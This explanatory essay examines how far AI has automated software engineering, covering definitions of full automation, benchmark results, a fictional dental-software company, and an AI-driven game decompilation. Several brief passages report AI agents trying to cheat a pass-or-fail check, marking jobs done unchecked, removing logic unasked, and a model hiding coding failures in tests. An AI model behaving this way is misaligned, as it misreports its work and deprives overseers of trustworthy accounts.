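# Full automation of software engineering and its effect on AI research

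## What would full automation of software engineering mean?

Software engineering includes deciding what a program should do, then designing, writing, testing and maintaining it. Writing the code is only part of the job, and it is the part AI has taken over fastest. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, with human developers reviewing the output (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). For some engineers, the share is higher. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months, including 22 separate changes he shipped in a single day (Fortune, 2026).

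Cherny still shipped the changes himself, and Google still needs its reviewers. Full automation would mean that AI does the whole job, but people in the field disagree about what that includes. The choice of definition affects forecasts: the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that changing it can easily double or triple the expected wait for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Full automation would also matter outside the software industry. AI companies build AI out of software, so if programming no longer needed people, AI might improve faster too, though how much faster is disputed.

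### One feature, from request to repair

Larkfield, an invented company, sells appointment software to dental clinics. A receptionist at one clinic complains that patients phone all day to move their appointments, and asks whether they could do it by replying to the reminder text. Somebody at Larkfield has to judge whether this feature is worth building for that clinic and the other four hundred. An AI system can search old support messages and count how many clinics have made the same complaint, but whether to spend the next month on this feature or on billing is a business decision.

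The next step is to write the specification, a precise statement of what the feature must do. It has to cover how late a patient may move an appointment, what happens if two patients ask for the same slot in the same minute, and what happens if someone just texts back "can't make it". AI can draft a specification in a minute and will often include cases that people forgot. But it can't find out that one clinic charges for late changes unless that is recorded somewhere it can look. The design step then settles how the new part fits the old ones, including where to store a provisional booking and what happens to that booking if the text-message service goes down. AI can propose several designs and argue for one. A bad design may cause no problems for two years and then cause serious ones.

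Next, a person or a coding agent writes the code. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, whereas earlier tools offered one suggestion at a time. Larkfield's agent takes the instruction, searches the existing code for the calendar, edits six files, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. In April 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described the coding AIs of mid-2025 as becoming less like assistants and more like employees, taking instructions over workplace chat and making substantial changes on their own. That description now fits ordinary practice.

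The agent also writes the tests, small programs that run the feature and compare the result with the expected one. These catch many mistakes, but if the agent bases both the code and the tests on the same misreading of the specification, the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

That is one reason to review the agent's work, which it packages as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reads before it joins the shared code. The reader is now often another AI. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders described in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the 45% figure. But *Artificial Intelligence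 in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found much the same in work records from 718 firms, where reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision after the firms adopted agents.

After approval, Larkfield switches the feature on for five clinics, watches for errors, then switches it on for the rest. The company then has to operate it, including on the night when the text-message provider fails and patients' replies vanish. Agents can read the logs, find the fault and often repair it, if the company has given them access. Maintenance never ends, because the provider changes its interface, a privacy law changes, or clinics want the feature in Spanish. Agents are well suited to much of this work. According to The Decoder, Google said that agents and developers working together finished one complex code migration (moving old code to a new system) six times faster than a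 year earlier.

So AI contributes something at every stage. The work left to people at a company like Larkfield is mostly choosing, checking and answering for the result. Osmani, who co-wrote a Google white paper on agents, describes the job in the essay *The New Software Lifecycle* (2026) as moving from writing code to judging it.

### Programmers have automated programming before

Machines have previously taken over most of what programmers wrote. A processor runs machine code, long sequences of very simple numerical instructions, and early programmers wrote those instructions themselves. In the 1950s, assemblers and then compilers, programs that translate a more readable language into machine code, took over this task. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, recall that people at the time reasonably called this "automatic programming", and suggest that Fortran,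 an early language for scientists, was arguably a bigger step than anything that had come after it. Nobody uses the phrase for a compiler today, because the goal is now to automate more than compilers do.

Libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, later had a similar effect. In 2000, a web developer who wanted a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls had to write a large amount of custom code. By 2025 it took a few lines. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) cite both this example and the compiler in *How to fully automate software engineering*, and note that the number of software engineers grew over those 25 years even though people write only a tiny fraction of all machine code. Rich and Waters had already offered a reason, which is that demand for software is extremely elastic, meaning that people want far more of it when it gets cheaper. Rich and Waters expected most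 of the gains from automation to go into applications that were "enormous rather than merely huge".

A compiler translates decisions that a programmer has already made about what a program should do. Compilers therefore left those decisions to people and gave them more to make, whereas a coding agent makes some of them itself. The growth in jobs is decent evidence about automation that leaves other work for people to move into, but weak evidence about automation that doesn't. Erdil and colleagues accept this, and expect the old pattern to hold in the short term but end once AI can do the full range of the work.

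The best-known argument that some of the work will always remain comes from *No Silver Bullet*, in which the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident. Essential difficulty lies in working out the interlocking concepts that make up a program, such as what data it holds, how the items relate, and what should happen when. Accidental difficulty comes from expressing those concepts in a form that a machine will run. High-level languages had removed much of the accidental difficulty, and Brooks reports that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. But the gain from removing accidental difficulty is limited. If accidental work takes up a fraction *a* of all the time, a tool that removes all of it speeds up the work by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). If accidental work takes half the time, the most anyone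 can gain is 2x, and a tenfold gain would require it to take nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that it took anywhere near that much, and predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

On this account, the remaining work is inherently hard because no two parts of a program are alike, the program has to conform to the arbitrary rules of other people's systems, its users keep wanting it changed, and nobody can draw a useful picture of it. Brooks considered artificial intelligence as a remedy and dismissed it, arguing that the hard thing is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

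The arithmetic still holds for any tool that only writes code. Brooks's dismissal of AI has held up less well. He had in mind mainly expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and did not expect them to do the conceptual work. But the essay counts specification, design and testing the concept as the essential part, and today's agents do some of all three. Essential work is difficult for whoever does it, and the essay gives no argument that only people can do it. Brooks also thought that clients cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried a few versions, so he recommended quick prototypes. Agents can build these very quickly. Larkfield could put three versions of the texting feature in front of the receptionist in one afternoon.

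Rich and Waters criticized the dream of automatic programming on different grounds in a 1988 article, which their 1992 text restates. They identified six myths in what they called the "cocktail party" description, in which an end user writes a brief requirement, a system with knowledge only of programming turns it into an efficient program, and there is no more programming. Two of the myths concerned the machine's abilities. They argued that a system that talks to end users needs knowledge of their field, so a fully automatic system for every purpose would have to be an expert in everything, and they saw no hint that AI was close to that. They also judged conversation in natural language to be far beyond the AI of the day. These two arguments have lost most of their force, because current language models can converse in plain English and have a fair amount of knowledge about fields as different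 as accounting and dentistry.

Their remaining points were about the people who want the software, and these have aged better. Requirements are never complete. Rich and Waters give the example of a cash machine, where "the customer enters a password and selects an amount" leaves open the layout of every screen, the response time, the protection against fraud inside the bank and the handling of every possible error. Programming also doesn't proceed directly from requirements to program, because users find out what they want by seeing what they get. Programming does not disappear either, since maintaining a complicated spreadsheet is very similar to programming, and large projects persist because ambitions grow. Rich and Waters expected future systems to be more like vacuum cleaners, which save labour but need someone to push them, than like self-cleaning ovens.

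All this shows that someone has to keep talking to the customer, but not that a person has to do it. If an AI can ask the receptionist the right questions, notice the contradictions and come back with a revised version, then the argument doesn't require any human other than the receptionist.

### From most of the lines to none of the engineers

The weakest definition of automation in use is that AI writes most lines of code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of them, and in February 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and elsewhere. Patel objected that compilers already write all the lines. Amodei agreed, called the share of lines a "very weak criterion", and listed stronger ones in order. The first is that AI writes 100% of the lines. The next is that AI does 90% of software tasks from end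 to end, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, followed by 100% of today's tasks. Amodei said engineers may find new higher-level work even at that point. He placed a 90% fall in demand for engineers at a later stage.

A share of tasks is a better measure than a share of lines of code because it covers all the work from request to maintenance. But someone has to decide what counts as one task, and new tasks keep appearing as old ones disappear.

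The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a different kind of milestone, the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A note to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact test. An AI qualifies if a present-day AI company that replaced all its human coders with the AI, and gave it 5% of the company's computing power, would work as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. The milestone covers only coding, and the group treats skill at choosing and interpreting experiments separately.

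Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI, use the strictest definition. They count software engineering as fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise, including managers who can tell a sound design from a fragile one. They think this would require an AI that could replace a person in nearly any job done at a computer. They therefore suggest that software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs to start being automated and among the last to be fully automated.

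Suppose now that agents write 90% of Larkfield's code and that a human engineer reviews every change.

| Definition | What one has to find out | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most lines | Where each new line came from | Meets it |
| AI completes most tasks | Who did each task from start to finish | Depends on whether review is a task of its own or a part of every task |
| Automated Coder | Whether losing the engineers would hurt more than losing the AI | Almost certainly fails |
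| Mechanize's standard | Whether the company still needs anyone with software expertise | Fails |

The agents' 90% share of lines isn't enough to tell whether Larkfield has reached the Automated Coder milestone, which strictly applies only to AI companies. Suppose engineers and agents together finish 20 features a month. Without the agents, the engineers write the code themselves and finish 10. Without the engineers, the agents finish perhaps one before unnoticed mistakes pile up. Larkfield would therefore keep its engineers if it had to choose. But review can be a formality. If the reviewers had found nothing worth fixing for a year, and the agents could also handle the specifications and overnight failures, the company might have passed the milestone without anybody noticing, with the share of lines still at 90%.

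### A preference and a percentage

Compilers show the difference most clearly. They have long produced more than 99% of machine code. But a software company in 1990 that had to choose between its compilers and its programmers would have kept the programmers. They could have written machine code by hand if necessary, while the compilers would have produced nothing without them. Cotra makes the same point about farming, where losing tractors and other machines would cut yields by well over 90% and losing people would cut them by 100%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more useful.

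AI's share of code can also rise without AI replacing anyone. If Larkfield's engineers write 1,000 lines a month, and agents add 9,000 lines that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 90% but the engineers still write as much as before. The extra code also doesn't reliably lead to more products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains in writing code only partly translated into more software being released and used, because later steps that depend on people limited the effect.

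A company's preference cannot be observed directly. Google can count lines of code, but no company is going to dismiss its engineers for a month as a test, so any claim that a company has reached Automated Coder will rest on an estimate. The comparison can also change over time. Engineers who have not written code by hand for three years may be worse at it than they were, which would make the AI look better even if it had not improved. The AI Futures Project's exact test avoids most of that problem by comparing the AI with what human coders can do today.

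Automated Coder is roughly what Cotra calls parity for programming, the point at which removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. Parity comes after adequacy, when AI can produce anything at all without people, and before supremacy, when removing the people would raise output, as it already would in chess. At Larkfield, parity would mean that agents could finish a little over 10 features a month by themselves, compared with 20 with the engineers' help. Dismissing the engineers would still reduce output by nearly half, so the company might well keep all of them, even though it would give them up before its AI if forced to choose.

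## Which software tasks can AI do, and which still need people?

Whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI depends on what the engineers do that the AI can't. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, drew up a list of software tasks that is still a good map of the work, although AI has overtaken much of what they wrote about its abilities. They sorted the tasks into six groups:

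- generating code from a description
- transforming existing code, by tidying it (refactoring), migrating it to a new language or system, or making it faster
- testing and analysing programs, which includes finding and repairing bugs
- maintenance, meaning documentation, the review of proposed changes, and answering questions about how the code works
- "scaffolding and meta-code", the accounts, access keys and configuration files that a program needs before it will run
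- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires

Gu and colleagues' list of tasks has no separate group for requirements, architecture or coordination. They hoped AI would take over routine development and leave people to decide what to build and how to balance difficult trade-offs, so the list mostly covers the work they wanted to hand over. They bring up the rest in their discussion of obstacles.

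Any of these tasks can be trivial or very hard, so they added three measures. Scope ranges from a single function to a whole file to an entire project. Logical complexity ranges from programs that store and retrieve records, which take almost no reasoning, to cracking a cipher. The third is how much of the work a person does. At low autonomy, a programmer gives the AI small pieces to fill in. At high autonomy, the AI works out what needs changing, writes the code and the tests, and turns to a person only for help or a final check.

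In early 2025, Gu and colleagues judged that AI struggled with tasks of large scope and high complexity, that most coding systems worked with low to medium autonomy, and that most didn't use ordinary programming tools such as debuggers. None of this is true of the best agents of late 2026. Their judgments about particular tasks have held up to varying degrees, and they overestimated how well AI could review code.

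### Writing code and fixing bugs

Gu and colleagues considered reliable code generation in large codebases an unsolved problem. A developer's account from 2026, *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, shows how far agents have come with new code. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which allocates memory and processor time. Starting from an empty project, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote a task list that put each part after the parts it relied on, and copied the layout of Microsoft's kernel. It then completed the list and ran the kernel in an emulator (software that imitates a computer), where it passed all the self-tests. The task had project-level scope and fairly high complexity, and the model worked with high autonomy. But the conditions were close to ideal, because there was no existing code to break and Microsoft had settled the design long ago.

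Most professional programmers change code that already exists. Much of the evidence on how well AI does this work comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically graded tasks. In the best known, SWE-bench, an AI tries to fix a real problem reported in an open-source project, and tests check the repair. The first three scores in the table below come from DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026). The Coding Agent Index score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The two security scores come from Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

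| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair reported problems in real projects | 95.0% | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Complete harder tasks of a similar kind | 80.3% | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| FrontierCode Diamond | Write high-quality code that others can maintain | 29.3% | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Coding Agent Index | Complete several kinds of coding-agent test | 70 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
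| SRE-Bench | Work out a finished program without its source code | 88.0% on one attempt | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ExploitBench | Exploit security flaws | 100% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since June, so the first three scores probably understate what the best models can do now. Strong models already score at or near the maximum on SWE-bench Verified and ExploitBench, so these benchmarks can barely be used to distinguish between them, if at all. GPT-6 Astra also came close to the maximum on SRE-Bench, solving 99.2% of its problems within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

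AI has far more room to improve on FrontierCode Diamond. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro but only 5.7% on FrontierCode. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that AI is much better at writing code that works than code that other programmers would want to keep. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, more than double Claude Opus 4.8's 13.4%.

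Newer models aren't always better at coding. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on the firm's general index in November and none on its coding index. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol lost three points on the coding index, mainly because it scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on questions about a codebase, where it left out key facts more often. A programmer who relies on an incomplete answer may change the wrong code or not realize what else depends on the code they change.

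Gu and colleagues complained that most coding benchmarks tested little besides code generation, and that most left people out of the process entirely. They also noted that old problems get into training data, so a model may have seen the answers, and that automated tests can't capture everything that makes software good, such as a well-designed screen. A SWE-bench task starts after somebody has noticed and described a problem, and it ends before anybody has released the fix.

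### Rebuilding a game from the finished program

Agents do best when they have an exact target, and in autumn 2026 hobbyists gave them one, the matching decompilation of video games. Decompilation is an attempt to recover readable source code from machine code. In a matching decompilation, the programmer rewrites the source code until the original compiler turns it into a file identical to the published game, byte for byte. A moderately sized game used to take a group of active volunteers years, according to the administrator of the hobbyist site decomp.dev, quoted in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026).

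Agents took over this decompilation work in stages. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* describes a process in which the author still chose each function, tried it by hand first, and used agents as research assistants. The author thought hands-off decompilation was a long way off. A later post on the same blog, *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, describes leaving Claude to do it. Claude took a function, tried to match it, and saved the work if it succeeded. It was instructed to give up after ten attempts without progress. In a brief experiment, the stronger model Claude Opus matched five of seven functions that had been too hard for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

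*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a much larger attempt, in which a small team spent three months having agents rebuild a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009. In the first month, three agents rebuilt the code and a fourth reviewed it. The agents read the machine code with a professional tool, kept a list of open jobs on the code-hosting site GitHub, and messaged one another and the team on the chat service Discord. After four weeks they had rebuilt about 80% of the game, which could start, display its main menu and load maps.

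The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. Agents had passed the wrong inputs to functions, given data the wrong types, made up some logic, and removed other logic they judged unnecessary. The original game read its settings straight from memory, but the agents had replaced this with a lookup that was orders of magnitude slower.

Heumann's explanation is that the team never defined "correct". It wanted a faithful copy, but also bug fixes, better security and versions for other systems. A difference from the original could therefore be a mistake or an improvement, and the reviewing agent couldn't reliably tell which. It tended to accept whatever justification the other agents had written in their comments.

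The team postponed the improvements and added an automatic check that passed or failed each rebuilt function by comparing it with the original. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents first tried to cheat the check. By October, though, 99% of the game's functions were present, 83% matched the original byte for byte, and Heumann had said the game was fully playable. Heumann estimated that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions or at least $200,000 without them.

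Better AI only partly explains why so many games were decompiled at once. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* also credits the pass-or-fail check, mature tools, and the five or six years of work that volunteers had already put into many of the projects. In those cases AI mostly completed the final part of the work, where such projects used to stall. The decomp.dev administrator agreed that AI could greatly speed up the work, given "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews", but complained that opportunists were taking volunteers' unfinished work and rushing out barely functional versions of games. The administrator also said that AI had broken the community side of the hobby. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the site then disabled its public index and stopped accepting new projects, though it still tracks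 existing ones.

The same method works on commercial software wherever someone can run the old and new programs and compare their outputs. TechSpot's example is the batch jobs that banks run. Gu and colleagues noted that more than 220 billion lines of COBOL, a language from around 1960, were still in use, mostly in finance, and called moving them to a modern language a monumental undertaking. They thought migrations in general needed substantial human oversight. The translation now looks much easier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the models with helping its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", though this claim comes from a product announcement and the engineers were still involved. A bank would also want somebody to decide when the new system was safe to switch on, because comparing outputs doesn't determine how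 much risk the bank should take.

### Adding a button

Most new software has no finished version to compare it with. *"Coding is solved" misses the point* (Mastykarz, 2026) uses the example of a request that sounds small, "add a button", and lists what someone in a large organisation must find out before writing any code: which team and which part of the system are responsible for the function, whether something similar already exists, why nobody built it before, what the security rules are, what else the change will affect, and what the business is trying to achieve.

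Suppose a clinic asks Larkfield for a button that cancels all of a dentist's appointments for the day, to use when the dentist is ill. In minutes, an agent with access to Larkfield's code can answer several of the questions this raises. It can find the code that cancels a single appointment, trace what else happens when an appointment is cancelled, and copy the style of the surrounding buttons. The clinic could try a working button the same afternoon.

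But the clinic hasn't said what "cancel" means. The system could text all the patients at once, or it could give the receptionist a list so patients in pain get a call first. It could refund deposits or carry them over to the next appointment. If nobody raises these questions, the agent will settle them itself, because the code has to do something. Rich and Waters pointed out earlier that requirements are never complete. Gu and colleagues add that longer programs have more gaps, and that the AI's code fills them with choices people used to make deliberately.

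It may be even harder to discover why the button doesn't already exist. Perhaps Larkfield had one in 2023, a receptionist pressed it by accident, and thirty patients lost their appointments. As with the clinic that charges for late changes, an agent can find this out only if somebody recorded it. Otherwise, somebody has to know which engineer to ask.

A good agent would ask about the deposits before it started, and a careless human programmer might not, so the two cases differ in more than whether they suit machines or people. At Larkfield, somebody has to create the standard before anyone can check the work against it. Larkfield can test that deposits go back to patients only after someone has decided that they should. Heumann's team had a complete game to copy and still ran into this problem because it added improvements to the goal.

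The evidence is also weaker for requests like the one for the button. The rebuilt game is playable, and 83% of its functions are exact copies. Nobody can calculate a similar percentage for the button, because there is no reference program to compare it with. The evidence there is mostly the testimony of experienced engineers.

### Testing, security and running the system

Gu and colleagues describe a testing system at Meta in which an engineer says what kind of bug to worry about, the AI plants bugs of that kind in the code, and the system develops tests that catch them. Engineers accepted 73% of its tests for Messenger and WhatsApp. Agents can now also test a program by using it. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can install software, click through a website to check that its features work, and troubleshoot problems that appear on the screen. The announcement quotes the makers of the coding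 agent Devin, who found the videos of Devin's tests easier to follow with Astra, which suggests that people still review the tests.

Formal verification offers much stronger guarantees than testing, but few companies use it. Gu and colleagues identified writing a complete and correct specification as the main difficulty in verifying everything a program does. The proofs are probably much less of an obstacle now, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. But proving that Larkfield's button meets its specification wouldn't help if the specification had the wrong rule about deposits.

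AI's progress in security has been especially fast. In 2025, Gu and colleagues thought AI could spot minor bugs but would have trouble with vulnerabilities buried deep in large programs. They considered manual work by security researchers the only practical way to find flaws unknown to a program's developers. GPT-6 Astra's results on ExploitBench and SRE-Bench show that this judgement is out of date, at least for attacking programs and working out how they function. The same skills help defenders. Anthropic says its models have helped them secure critical software through Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted partners. DataNorth reports that Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to members of that programme. People still decide who may use these abilities and which systems to protect first, even if they contribute little to the technical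 search.

Performance work should suit agents for the same reason that decompilation does. Speed is easy to measure, so an agent can time each change and try again. But Gu and colleagues pointed out that a faster program may use more memory or be harder to read, and that the right balance depends on things outside the code, such as the hardware. They doubted that high autonomy was desirable for this work. Heumann's agents made the game slower when nobody was measuring its speed. This was as much an architecture failure as a performance one, because the agents had changed how the game stored its settings when they only had to copy it.

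Operations covers setting a system up, keeping it running and repairing it when it fails. Gu and colleagues considered much of the setup work simple but dependent on knowledge of the particular application, so people often had to step in. In one of their examples, models setting up a group of servers gave a single role permission both to fetch software and to read a database, which was more access than it needed. GPT-6 Astra can install and troubleshoot software, which is an advance, but this doesn't show that it would get the permissions right. On Heumann's project, some agents sat idle watching the build system even though they received automatic messages when a build failed, which only wastes time on a hobby project but would be noticed by patients if it happened at a clinic.

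Gu and colleagues underestimated code review, which they thought generally needed little complex reasoning and would be relatively easy to automate. Kerner's survey found that agents now review a lot of code. Heumann's reviewing agent caught bugs, but it let architectural changes through as long as they seemed to fit the project's goal, and it accepted the explanations in the comments. A review is less useful if the reviewer relies on the author's account of the work, especially when that account may be unreliable. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. Owen warns that the number means little by itself because the report's headline omits what OpenAI compared the model with. The advice to run the tests and read the changes before accepting them is sound either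 way.

Coordination on Heumann's project went better than one might expect, partly because a game divides neatly into files that agents can rebuild separately. The agents could handle the messages and the job list, but they lost focus over time. They started new functions before finishing old ones and sometimes marked jobs as done without checking them properly. The team had to write a document explaining the goal, the working methods and what to avoid, and set a timer that prompted the agents to reread it every hour. Heumann says this worked really well through to the end of the project.

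Task by task, the division of labour in late 2026 looks roughly like this:

| Task | What agents can do unaided | What people still do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Build sizeable new programs from a clear description | Decide what is worth building | The Windows-style kernel |
| Bug fixing | Repair most well-described faults | Decide which faults matter | SWE-bench |
| Testing | Write tests and try out the program | Choose the risks to test for, check the results | Gu and colleagues; OpenAI's announcement |
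| Refactoring | Rewrite working code | Judge whether it has become easier to maintain | FrontierCode Diamond, indirectly |
| Migration | Translate code when they can compare it with the original | Define a match, approve the switch | Heumann; Anthropic's announcement |
| Performance | Try out changes against a speed measurement | Choose between speed, memory and readability | Mostly inference |
| Security | Analyse programs and exploit flaws | Control access, set priorities | SRE-Bench, ExploitBench |
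| Operations | Install software and troubleshoot visible faults | Grant permissions, take responsibility for the live system | OpenAI's announcement |
| Requirements | Draft a specification and list open questions | Answer the questions | Engineers' testimony |
| Architecture | Follow an established design | Judge new designs and unrequested changes | The kernel; Heumann |
| Review | Catch many bugs | Question the design and the author's reasons | Heumann |
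| Coordination | Share out work that divides neatly | Set the goal and keep agents to it | Heumann |

For several of these rows, the only evidence is a single project or a company's description of its own product. The evidence is strongest for bug fixing and security, which have standard tests, and weakest for performance and operations.

### Is coding "solved"?

Some engineers think coding is already over. ριтєя мαяχ (2026), a software engineer at JPMorgan Chase with more than 15 years of experience, makes this claim in *Coding is over. Get over it*, though not on the bank's behalf. Hale (2026) reports a similar view from an engineer at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, in *Microsoft engineer claims 'typing code is absolutely over'*. The evidence for their view extends well beyond benchmarks. In October 2026, Koebler found mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's creative programs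 and Microsoft Office, products that normally cost hundreds of dollars a year. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that software engineers kept saying the software subscription business was dying.

Mastykarz partly agrees, saying that people who call coding solved are "increasingly right" if "coding" means turning a well-specified problem into a program that runs. But Mastykarz argues that organisations need more than that, and that language models have solved software engineering only to the extent that word processors solved journalism, by making the output easier to produce. The comparison understates what the models do, because word processors don't write articles. It describes the remaining work better, since a newspaper with unlimited free articles would still have to decide which stories to pursue and check whether they were true.

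Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, disagrees more deeply and doesn't accept that language models write decent code at all. Ewerlöf argues that code is a by-product of coming to understand a problem, and that people can't take responsibility for a system they don't understand. Ewerlöf allows three cases where nobody needs to read the code: a quick trial of an idea, software for one's own use, and cyberattacks, where the risk falls on somebody else. The essay was popular with programmers on Hacker News, which at least shows that many of them share Ewerlöf's frustration.

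Ewerlöf's claim about code quality is getting harder to defend. FrontierCode Diamond was designed to measure quality, and the best score cited above, 29.3%, is more than double that of an earlier Claude model, though it leaves most of the benchmark unsolved. The argument about responsibility is stronger. Someone who finds a mistake in a private tool they built can start again. Larkfield can't do that with four hundred clinics' appointments, so somebody there has to understand the system well enough to take responsibility for it. That person could perhaps rely on an AI's explanation instead of reading the code, but the explanation would have to be right, and GPT-6.2 Sol got worse at this kind of question.

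In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) go furthest in arguing that software will still need engineers. They compare the work to a sandwich whose layers are deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that more capable AI won't be enough by itself to automate the other two. They seem right about some of the work in those outer layers and wrong about the rest. However capable a model is, people would still have to give it the authority to spend Larkfield's money or accept legal responsibility for a clinic's records. But deciding and delivering also include finding out which team owns a button, noticing that nobody has mentioned deposits, and reading old support messages. Agents already do some of this, and better models with more access to a company's records should be able to do more.

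## Why are the remaining tasks hard to automate?

Agents do best on work that a program can check, and a common explanation is how AI companies train them. A language model first learns to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Companies repeat this for an enormous number of attempts, so the grader has to be fast and cheap to run. It also has to be accurate, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including mistakes the grader misses.

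Suppose a model writes ten versions of the code that refunds deposits when one of Larkfield's clinics cancels a dentist's appointments for the day. Tests run in seconds and show that three versions refund the right amounts, so training can favour what the model did differently in those three. It is much harder to grade whether the design will still be easy for Larkfield to change in two years, because the result isn't known until then and also depends on everything else engineers have done to the code. A receptionist can say sooner whether they like a new button, but no receptionist will try the ten thousand versions that training might need.

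Refactoring is also hard to evaluate. Gu and colleagues point out that it is often meant to make code easier to read, maintain or extend, and that these qualities are hard to quantify and depend on the context. As a rule of thumb, some programmers move code into a shared function once it appears in three places. But sharing can make a program harder to follow, and a test suite can't show whether the change was worth it.

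Task size seems to matter less than one might expect. The research group Epoch AI built the benchmark *MirrorCode* with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. The agent gets a program's documentation, some sample tests, and a copy of the program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. It then has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing a table of expected answers. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The best rebuilt versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The original open-source code may have been in the models' training data, which could inflate the results, but agents also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having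 memorised.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a far smaller task that a newer Claude model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed. The model had to write a function that prints warnings in a standard form, and use it wherever the program printed a warning. When a warning ran over several lines, the model sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. Users would see the same text either way, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each. The project's maintainer considered this a reason to reject the model's change, and no test of the program's current output would have caught the problem.

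### The Mechanize argument

In May 2025, Erdil and colleagues developed the grading problem into a general account of how AI would take over software engineering. They pointed out that AI already beat most engineers at narrow coding tasks, yet anyone who worked with an agent soon learned to supervise it very closely. They accepted that models learn much less efficiently than human brains, which sceptics take as a sign that the whole approach will fail, but they concluded that developers needed better data. They compared the situation to training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on only the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little however much computing power OpenAI had.

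Their plan begins by training the model on records of professionals doing the job. Reinforcement learning alone would struggle to get started, because if a model fails at every attempt, all the scores are the same and there are no better attempts to reinforce. If demonstrations raised the success rate from practically zero to one in twenty, a hundred attempts would include about five successes to learn from.

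The model next practises in training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks, tools and automatic grading. Erdil and colleagues thought the environments of 2025 were crude. They compared training in them to learning software engineering without internet access or virtual machines, using a version of the chat program Slack without search or notifications, and never working with more than two people at once. A model trained this way would get good at a few narrow tasks and do poorly elsewhere. They saw this as another shortage of data, and expected richer and more varied environments to produce more general skill, as training on huge amounts of text had. They expected that models would eventually learn on the job from their own successes and failures, without a purpose-built grader.

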